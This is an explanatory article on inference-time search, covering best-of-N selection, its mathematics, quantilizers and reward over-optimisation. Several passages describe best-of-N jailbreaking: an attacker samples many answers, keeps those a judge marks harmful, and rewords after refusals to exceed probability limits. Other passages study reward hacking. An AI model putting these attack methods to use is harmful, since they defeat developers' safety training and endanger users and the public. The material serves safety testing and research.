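# Inference-time search as a tool of alignment and of attack

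## What is inference-time search, and who uses it?

Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference-time search uses computing power at that stage to generate several candidate outputs from a language model and choose among them. The simplest form, best-of-N, draws N independent answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Developers use search to get more helpful or more accurate answers from an existing model. Attackers use it to get answers the model usually refuses to give, and safety testers copy the attackers to find out how often that works.

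### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over answers, and the answer the user sees is one draw, or sample, from it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write this distribution as π_ref(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. The subscript stands for the reference model, which the search draws samples from but does not change.

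A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. The model outputs a number for each token, and the software divides these numbers by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. For example, if two possible next tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the split is about 99 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 75 to 25 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most likely token is always chosen, so drawing again only repeats the same result.

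Whether a model refuses a request also depends on chance. Safety training makes a refusal very probable when the request is harmful, but it seldom makes every other answer impossible. If refusals have 98% of the probability on some prompt, about one sample in fifty will be something else. The first few tokens can matter a lot because the model conditions everything later on them, so an answer that happens to open by complying tends to continue that way. A user who gets a refusal, repeats the request word for word and then gets an answer has drawn a less likely response that was already possible the first time.

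A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, defines the term similarly, referring to adversarial prompts. That wording emphasizes the cleverness of the prompt, but attackers can also rely on the number of tries through repeated sampling, and they can easily combine the two.

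### Best-of-N step by step

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix a prompt and a number N.
2. Draw N answers from the reference model, each without regard to the others.
3. Pass every answer to a scorer, which returns a number for each.
4. Return the answer with the highest number and throw away the rest.

With N = 4 and scores of 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7, the user gets the second answer. This takes four times as much sampling as one answer, plus four calls to the scorer.

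Developers can't measure helpfulness directly, so they usually score answers with a reward model, which is trained to estimate how good an answer is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by showing paid labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post, asking which was better, and training a model to predict the choice. With this method, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. In the example above, a labeller would prefer the winner, at 1.1, to the runner-up, at 0.7, about 60% of the time, and to the answer at −0.4 about 82% of the time.

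The developer cares about the true reward but cannot observe it directly, and the reward model only approximates it. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A search that uses such a reward model will lean towards long answers even when people don't want them.

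A mathematician can use the same procedure as the developer. The prompt asks for a formal proof, the N samples are attempted proofs, and the scorer is a proof checker, a program that accepts valid proofs and rejects anything else. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are unchanged. The score now measures almost exactly what the mathematician wants, so the search can't select an invalid proof just because it looks convincing. Programmers who run automatic tests on each candidate program are in almost the same position, except that tests can miss bugs.

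An attacker prompts the model with a harmful request and replaces the proof checker with a judge, which is a model or a person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful (in other settings, whether it counts as correct). The attacker keeps any answer the judge marks as harmful. A safety tester inside a laboratory runs the same loop and counts those answers. From the defender's side, the attacker is returning the answer that scores lowest on safety. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this worst-of-N, which is best-of-N with the sign of the score reversed.

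The reward model picks an answer, and the judge then evaluates it. Both are often the same kind of software, but it helps to keep their roles separate, and Balashankar and colleagues used a judge separate from the reward model in their experiments. If one scorer did both jobs, measured quality would rise with N, the number of answers sampled, by construction, because adding more scores can't lower the highest one.

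Defenders can add a safety filter between steps 2 and 4. This is a classifier that rejects candidate answers it labels unsafe, so that the search picks the best of the rest. The attacker in the example has no reason to add a filter but may have to get past one, because companies also run classifiers around their products. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with its production safeguards switched off, and says that classifiers and other protections make a real attack much harder.

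### Counting successes

The per-prompt rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt on a given prompt succeeds. Success at N is the share of prompts in a set on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. When success means a harmful answer, researchers call this share the attack success rate at N. If attempts on a prompt are independent, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 2% chance per attempt grows to about 87% over a hundred attempts.

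People who test a model's abilities call the same measure pass@N. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of how laboratories test for dangerous abilities, lists pass@5 for long-form virology questions and pass@12 for hacking exercises. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reported the defender's success, counting the model as passing only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all n attempts.

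Success at N can overstate how well a search works, though, because it measures only whether a good answer is among the N samples. The mathematician will find that answer with the proof checker, but the developer, who relies on a reward model, may not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, proposes an experiment to test whether the reward model's picks are better than random ones. Developers often fine-tune a model on the winners of a best-of-N round. The experiment trains one copy on answers the reward model picked and another on answers picked at random. If the first copy does no better, either the reward model cannot tell good answers from bad ones or the samples gave it too little to choose from.

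### Relatives of best-of-N

Best-of-N is a parallel search because its attempts are independent and could all run at once. In sequential search, each attempt uses the results of earlier ones. A person who reads a refusal, considers the reason for it and rewords the request is searching sequentially. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra combined the two. Automated attackers adjusted their strategy from turn to turn within a conversation, and their budget was the number of such attacks they could make.

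Other methods differ from best-of-N mainly in where the choosing happens. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, draws many answers and returns the most common one. It needs no scorer, but it does need answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. The Future of Life Institute review includes a multiple-choice examination on biological risk scored by consensus over 32 samples. Beam search chooses while the answer is still being written, keeping only the few most probable beginnings after every token. Tree search also works on unfinished answers, but it scores intermediate steps of a solution and expands the promising ones. Long reasoning puts the extra computing power into one answer by letting the model write out a long chain of thought before it replies. It is sequential, since later thoughts can correct earlier ones. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI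 reasoning tests, counts long reasoning as one of three techniques behind current reasoning systems. *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (2025) divides the parallel methods into a divergence step, which produces several lines of reasoning, and a convergence step, which turns them into one response and is about as simple as possible in best-of-N.

### From summaries to frontier systems

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with one written by a human. They drew N summaries at a temperature of 0.7, kept the one with the top score, and asked people to judge the result as N grew. Picking by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than picking by reward model, and at a clearly lower level of quality. For their final human evaluations, they generated single summaries at a temperature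 of zero, where the model performed best. Best-of-N would not have helped at that setting, because all N summaries would have been the same.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used best-of-N as its main method. It gave versions of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained them to answer questions with references. At test time, the system drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, each with its own browsing session, and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, and to answers by the people who had demonstrated the task to it 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trained the model to score higher on the same reward model, produced answers that people preferred to the original model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was not significantly better than search alone.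 Nakano and colleagues suggest that search did better partly because browsing is unpredictable, and with 64 sessions the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight. The search needed no further training of the model, but it used many times the computing power for each question.

In late 2024, Hughes and colleagues published a study of inference-time search used as an attack, which they named best-of-N jailbreaking. By 2025, Balashankar and colleagues at Google were treating best-of-N and worst-of-N as two cases of the same mathematical problem and adjusting a model's training for each.

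Parallel sampling has moved from research papers into products. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) describes a model that uses "parallel thinking" to test several hypotheses at once. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the same approach for Gemini 3 Deep Think's scores on hard reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary reasoning model run with parallel computation at test time, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra would also get a Pro version.

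OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a model family, released in July, that offers both kinds of search as settings. The "max" setting gives the model more time to reason, check and revise, while "ultra" runs four agents in parallel by default, each a copy of the model that works through a task with tools. Ultra raised the flagship model's score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. These are small gains on tests the model had mostly solved already, but OpenAI also reports that the parallel agents reached strong results in less time. Ultra coordinates agents across different pieces of work, so it is not strictly best-of-N, which would make four complete attempts and keep only one. "Parallel" on a product page can mean either method, and results about best-of-N apply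 to such systems only to the extent that they generate alternatives and select among them.

The Pro versions also complicate safety testing. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro because the underlying model is the same. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could materially change the risk. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much a search can uncover behavior that rarely appears in single answers.

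If the same method can find both the best and the worst answers a model can give, how does safety change as developers and attackers spend more on inference? And if a tester samples a model once and gets a refusal, how much can they infer about the thousandth sample?

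## What does picking one of N samples do to the odds of each output?

Best-of-N can only return answers that the reference model could have given on a single try, so it changes only how likely each answer is. For a given N, the size of that change depends on where the answer ranks by score among all the answers the model could give to that prompt.

### From scores to ranks

An answer's quantile, C, is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. An answer with C = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them. Balashankar and colleagues call C the calibrated reward. For an answer drawn at random from the reference model, C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model or scorer, because a tenth of all answers lie in the top tenth by definition.

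Best-of-N uses only these ranks, so doubling every score doesn't change which answer wins. Raw scores are harder to interpret. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and found that the relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. Their method estimates a new answer's rank by sampling 100 answers to the same prompt and counting how many the new one beats. With that many samples, there is at least a 95% chance that every estimated quantile is within about 0.14 of the true one. This is enough to separate good answers from average ones, but not to tell the top 1% from the top 5%.

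### The odds of the winner

Suppose for now that no two samples ever tie. The best of N samples has a quantile of at most c only if all N samples do. Each sample does so with probability c, and the samples are independent, so the probability for all of them is c^N. Differentiating gives N·c^(N−1), the density of the winner's quantile. A single draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so the search multiplies the probability of each answer by N·C^(N−1):

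best-of-N: π_ref(y | x) · N · C^(N−1)

For worst-of-N, the lowest-scoring sample lies above c only if all N samples do, which has probability (1 − c)^N. The same steps then give:

worst-of-N: π_ref(y | x) · N · (1 − C)^(N−1)

Balashankar and colleagues state both formulas in a single lemma. Reversing the sign of the score changes C to 1 − C, which turns each formula into the other. For example, an answer that beat 90% of the others now beats 10% of them.

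As N grows, the search favors a narrower range of top-scoring answers. With N = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and the lowest-scoring answers almost never appear. With N = 100, an answer at the top becomes 100 times as likely and one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, but one at the 95th percentile comes up less often than it would without the search. The median answer almost never appears.

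### Win rate and KL divergence

Researchers usually summarise the effect of a search with two numbers. The first is the win rate, the probability that the search's answer outscores a single draw from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-N it is N/(N+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a simple explanation in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose the model produces N + 1 answers, and the search picks from N of them and competes against the other one. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, and the search loses only when the best is the one it couldn't pick.

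This win rate is based on the scorer's ratings. For N = 64, the formula gives 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its single answers only 68% of the time. Most of that difference arises because the reward model doesn't perfectly match human judgement.

The other number is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the search moves the distribution of answers. It is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Here that ratio is N·C^(N−1), so the average is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log C. For the winner of N samples, log C averages −1/N. The KL divergence is therefore

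log N − (N−1)/N

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Worst-of-N has the same KL divergence, because swapping C for 1 − C changes which answers gain but not by how much. Developers like a small KL divergence because it suggests that the model has kept the abilities it had before.

| N | Share of answers that become more likely | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 80.0% | 0.6 |
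| 16 | 17% | 94.1% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 6.4% | 98.5% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 99.0% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.9 |

Ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 nats, so the distance grows slowly compared with the cost.

### What ties change

These formulas assume that the N samples never tie. For years researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues in their work on summaries, treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because a single sample from the model is also the better answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

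Real prompts can behave like this. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, on questions that included "What is the capital of France?" The model gives nearly the same reply every time, and with about 20 samples the formula's value was already well above the true divergence. The formula is much more accurate for long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable, so the N samples almost never repeat. Published comparisons that relied on the formula were unfair to best-of-N because they overstated how far it moved the model. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the upper bound to a wider class of models, including image generators with continuous outputs.

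Ties are common in safety work. A model can repeat a stock refusal word for word, and a judge that outputs only yes or no gives every harmful answer the same score. Any bound on the harm from a search must therefore hold even when samples tie.

### A limit for every selection rule

Such a result exists, and its proof takes a few lines. Choose any set of answers, such as all the harmful ones, and let p be the probability that one sample from the reference model falls in it. A rule that picks one of N samples can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the samples is harmful. All N samples miss the set with probability (1 − p)^N. No rule can therefore return a harmful answer more often than

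1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np.

The second bound follows because adding up N chances of size p counts cases with several harmful samples more than once, so the sum can only be too high. Both bounds hold for any scorer, whether it is a reward model, a malicious judge, a committee of people or a coin toss, and however ties are broken. The first bound is the same expression as success at N for a single prompt, because an attacker with a perfect judge reaches it exactly. If p is zero, the chance of a harmful output stays zero at any N.

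Suppose one in a thousand answers to a prompt is harmful (p = 0.001), and the search draws N = 100 samples.

- If harmful answers always score lowest, the search returns one only when all 100 samples are harmful. The probability is 0.001^100, or 10^−300.
- If the score has nothing to do with harm, the search returns a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, just as a single draw does.
- If harmful answers always score highest, one harmful sample among the 100 is enough. The probability is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, slightly under the Np limit of 10%.

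The three cases use the same samples and the same amount of computing power, and differ only in how the scorer ranks the harmful answers.

Many scorers fall between these extremes. Best-of-100 returns a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time if harmful answers are spread evenly across the top half of the ranking, 1% if they are spread across the top tenth, and 6.3% if they are spread across the top hundredth. A reward model that mildly favours harmful answers therefore does limited damage at this N, but one that ranks them near the very top does almost as much as an attacker's judge. A developer who knows p but not how the reward model ranks harmful answers can still rely on the 10% ceiling.

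The ceiling is useful only while Np is small. With a thousand samples, the same prompt has a ceiling of 63%, and with ten thousand, the samples almost certainly include a harmful answer that a judge could pick.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a similar guarantee, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of them instead of taking the best one. The fraction is measured under a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. If people trading normally would almost never take actions that cause a crash, the quantilizer will seldom take them either.

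A quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions in the top fraction q by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. Suppose each action also does some harm that the utility function leaves out, and that this harm is never negative. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is ten times for picking from the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

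Best-of-N has the same guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, because its multiplier N·C^(N−1) never exceeds N. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1% by the same factor, while best-of-100 favours the very top and gives a little weight to answers further down. If harmful answers scored highest in the example above, the quantilizer would return one 10% of the time, against 9.5% for best-of-100.

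A developer can build a quantilizer from a language model by setting a threshold score and drawing answers until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues analysed this method under the name rewind-and-repeat. If a share q of answers reaches the threshold, the method needs 1/q draws on average, and its output distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the original model's. The answer it returns beats a single draw with probability 1 − q/2. To match best-of-100's win rate of 99.0%, rewind-and-repeat needs about 50 draws on average, but its KL divergence is 3.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

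*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee on harm holds when the score leaves out only harms, or benefits of limited size. If the missing benefits can be arbitrarily large, the guarantee fails. The base distribution might do well on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the top tenth by score might contain the harms without the benefits. In that setting, only copying the base distribution has a guaranteed level of performance.

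Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score was a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. In one, the score was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and a reinforcement learner trained on it leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping robot, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The bound does not guarantee that choosing from the top of the ranking improves on plain imitation, and in these experiments it sometimes did not.

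### Best-of-N and the KL penalty

Developers more often change the model's answers by training it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is to multiply the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

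Best-of-N has the same form. Its multiplier, N·C^(N−1), equals N·e^((N−1)·log C), so it is exactly the solution for a reward of log C and a penalty of β = 1/(N−1), which is about 0.01 for N = 100. If the aim is to maximize the win rate, the reward is C itself, and the solution is nearly the same. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80% and a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, while the smallest possible divergence at that win rate is 0.62. For best-of-100, the gap is less than 0.0001 nats. So if the only aim is to beat the reference model's answers without moving far from it, no amount of training could do much better than best-of-N.

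Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the exact solution is impossible to sample from directly, because choosing even the next token would require adding up the rewards of every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Best-of-N avoids the sum by scoring only finished answers. Khalaf and colleagues get closer still to the exact solution with a variant called best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of samples at random before each search. If the reward is uniformly distributed, as a quantile is, the variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum for the same expected reward.

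Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on KL divergence could help risk managers guarantee that a deployed system stays close to a safe reference model. But a KL bound alone permits much more harm than the cap on best-of-N. On the earlier prompt, where one answer in a thousand is harmful, best-of-100 moves the distribution by at most 3.6 nats and returns a harmful answer at most 9.5% of the time. A trained model that stays within the same 3.6 nats could give harmful answers 62% of the time, by making each of them 620 times as likely and reducing the probability of all other answers in proportion. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a bound on it can still allow a very large change to a few rare answers. A risk manager worried about rare harms should also ask for the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases.

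The same mathematics applies whatever the reward measures. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreaking as this same problem with an unsafe reward in place of the developer's. Beirami and colleagues also note that the near-optimality that makes best-of-N attractive for alignment explains why it can work as an attack.

### Where the limit fails

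The Np limit needs every sample to come from the distribution that defines p. Parallel search meets this condition, but sequential search usually doesn't.

Suppose a prompt has a success rate of p = 0.001. The chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is then at most 0.2%. But if the attacker reads the first refusal and rewords the request, and the new prompt has a success rate of 20%, the chance rises to about 20%, a hundred times the apparent limit. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the second sample came from a different distribution. For a list of prompts written in advance, the chance of at least one success is no more than the sum of their separate rates. When each prompt depends on the previous reply, that sum can't be calculated from the first prompt's rate. The same problem arises when a model reads its own earlier draft before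 writing another, even if no one intends harm.

A search can also exceed the limit within a single answer. In blockwise best-of-N, the software draws N versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. With ten blocks and four candidates for each, it generates about as much text as four complete answers. But the increases in likelihood multiply across blocks, so in principle the search could make a particular answer up to 4^10 (about a million) times as likely, whereas ordinary best-of-4 could make it only four times as likely. Beirami and colleagues describe the effective number of samples as exponentially larger, and show that the bound on KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks, which is 6.4 nats in this example. They also report that blockwise search achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with about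 a tenth as many candidates as ordinary best-of-N.

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A tenfold increase in the probability of an output may be tolerable for one decision, but over five linked decisions, the probability of a sequence of outputs can increase 100,000-fold. For an agent that selects among candidates at every step of a long task, the limit on the increase is found by multiplying together the number of candidates at each step, and it can be far larger than the N in the agent's settings.

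## When does picking the highest-scoring answer stop helping?

An answer can get the highest score among N candidates because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it, and a larger N produces more answers of both kinds. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the winner tends to overpay because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

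In a toy model, true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 10 samples then has an average score of 2.2, rising to 3.5 for 100 samples and 4.6 for 1,000. On average, half of each score is true reward and half is error.

In this model, true reward keeps rising as more samples are drawn, though only half as fast as the score. Reward over-optimisation is the point past which a higher reward-model score goes with lower true reward. A search reaches that point only if the scorer's errors are worse among the top-scoring answers than elsewhere.

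### Measuring the rise and fall

By 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because a full curve needs a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then ran best-of-N with each small model and scored the winning answers with the gold model.

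The gold score rose and then fell, and one curve fitted the results well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the search's answers and the original model's. The coefficient α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and β sets how quickly it falls off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the search does no better than a single draw.

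Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as N increases, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the peak is at N = 100, the formula predicts that 92% of the peak gain remains at N = 1,000 and that the gain disappears at about five million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it still held in a run that went up to N = 60,000. The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. A larger answering model gained less from the search because its single answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

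Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the "regressional" version, the search selects partly for noise, as in the toy model above, so the answers improve less than their scores do. In the "extremal" version, the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal version.

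The experiment can't detect the gold model's own mistakes. If labellers prefer answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers higher, and the search will seem to work. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so real over-optimisation could start earlier than their curves suggest.

### How far more preference data helps

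Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the N with the highest gold score.

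Their theory treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that setting no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts this ceiling by just 37%. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM), so a reward model trained on more comparisons can support a larger N.

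The fit is very good, but it doesn't establish the exact formula. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, while one in the square root of log M explained 99.2%. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M.

The proof also helps distinguish over-optimisation from a lack of data. It uses an ideal scorer that gives each answer the average true reward implied by the comparisons. An answer with little data behind it gets a middling score, so it doesn't win by chance. With this scorer, the winners' average score equals their average true reward, however many samples the search draws. A lack of data makes the gain level off. The gain shrinks only if the scorer is confidently wrong about some answers.

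### What a small average error can hide

Huang and colleagues study how much harm those errors can do in the worst case. They measure a reward model by ε², its average squared error over the reference model's answers to the prompt. For a search, they use regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of a better comparison model.

The compute required depends on how much the better model differs from the reference model. The coverage coefficient, C, measures this difference. It is the ratio of the probability the better model gives an answer to the probability the reference model gives it, averaged over the better model's answers. A large C means the reference model rarely produces good answers. For example, a model that picks evenly from the best 1% of the reference model's answers has C = 100.

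For any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases where the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the typical error is 0.1 (so ε² = 0.01) and C = 100, the regret can be at least 0.25. This is possible because the average error can be small even when the errors on a few answers are large. A reward model that is exactly right about 99% of answers and off by a full point on the other 1% also has an average squared error of 0.01. If the good answers are in that 1%, no amount of searching with this reward model can reliably find them.

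Best-of-N has a guarantee with two parts. Once N is large enough relative to C, its regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

where R_max is the top of the reward scale. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a bigger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better model's. The second term grows, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so the average squared error among its winners can be up to N times the average among ordinary answers.

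Choosing the N that balances the two terms gives a regret of roughly the cube root of C · ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for all methods is smaller, at the square root of C · ε². If C · ε² is 0.001, the cube root is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret of best-of-N is at least roughly the cube root at every N.

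These bounds are more useful for understanding the shape of the curve than for choosing N. With a typical error of 0.1, the second term reaches 1 at N = 100, which is the worst possible regret on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret with real reward models is usually much lower, because their errors aren't all where they would increase regret most.

### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-N, one number controls both how many answers the search examines and how strongly it favours the top. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method that they call inference-time pessimism. It aims for a fixed distribution in which each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by

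max{0, (score − λ)/β}

The developer chooses β, and the software sets the threshold λ so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers scoring below the threshold get zero probability, and above it the probability rises linearly with the score. For example, if four samples score 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7, and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and the answer scoring 1.1 gets three times the probability of the one scoring 0.7. With β = 0.1, the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability, as in best-of-N.

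To sample from this distribution, the software first draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The fall stops because more samples bring the output closer to the target distribution without changing that distribution, which never makes any answer more than about R_max/β times as likely as before. With the right β, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant, but that β depends on C and ε, which a developer seldom knows.

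Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drawing about 20,000 answers to each problem. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose at first and then fell as N approached 8,192, even though the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single draw, for best-of-8,192 and pessimistic sampling with OASST and with a much larger reward model, ArmoRM.

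| Model giving the answers | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weaker scorer, picking the best of 8,192 samples gave worse results than a single draw for every model, and pessimistic sampling prevented the loss. With the stronger scorer, plain best-of-N did best for all four models. Changing the scorer made far more difference than changing the selection method. The comparison also favours pessimistic sampling, since Huang and colleagues picked its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they tuned N as well, the two methods did about equally well. They attribute this to the task, because answers to maths problems are either right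 or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such rewards.

### Tuning to the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point as the search gets stronger. True reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer can look for the single peak. The theorem covers best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, their variant with a random number of samples.

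Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of these. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score, plus the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, drops to about 5% near N = 45, and climbs back to 63% at N = 1,000. That curve has two turning points, one more than the theorem allows. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if true reward, plotted against the score's rank, changes direction no more than once. This is plausible when a reward model is sound up to some level and misleading above it, but a developer should plot the whole curve before choosing the N at the first peak.

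The tuning method HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards. The true rewards might come from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every request. Once, before deployment, HedgeTune converts the scores to ranks and solves for the setting at which a slightly stronger search would not change the expected true reward.

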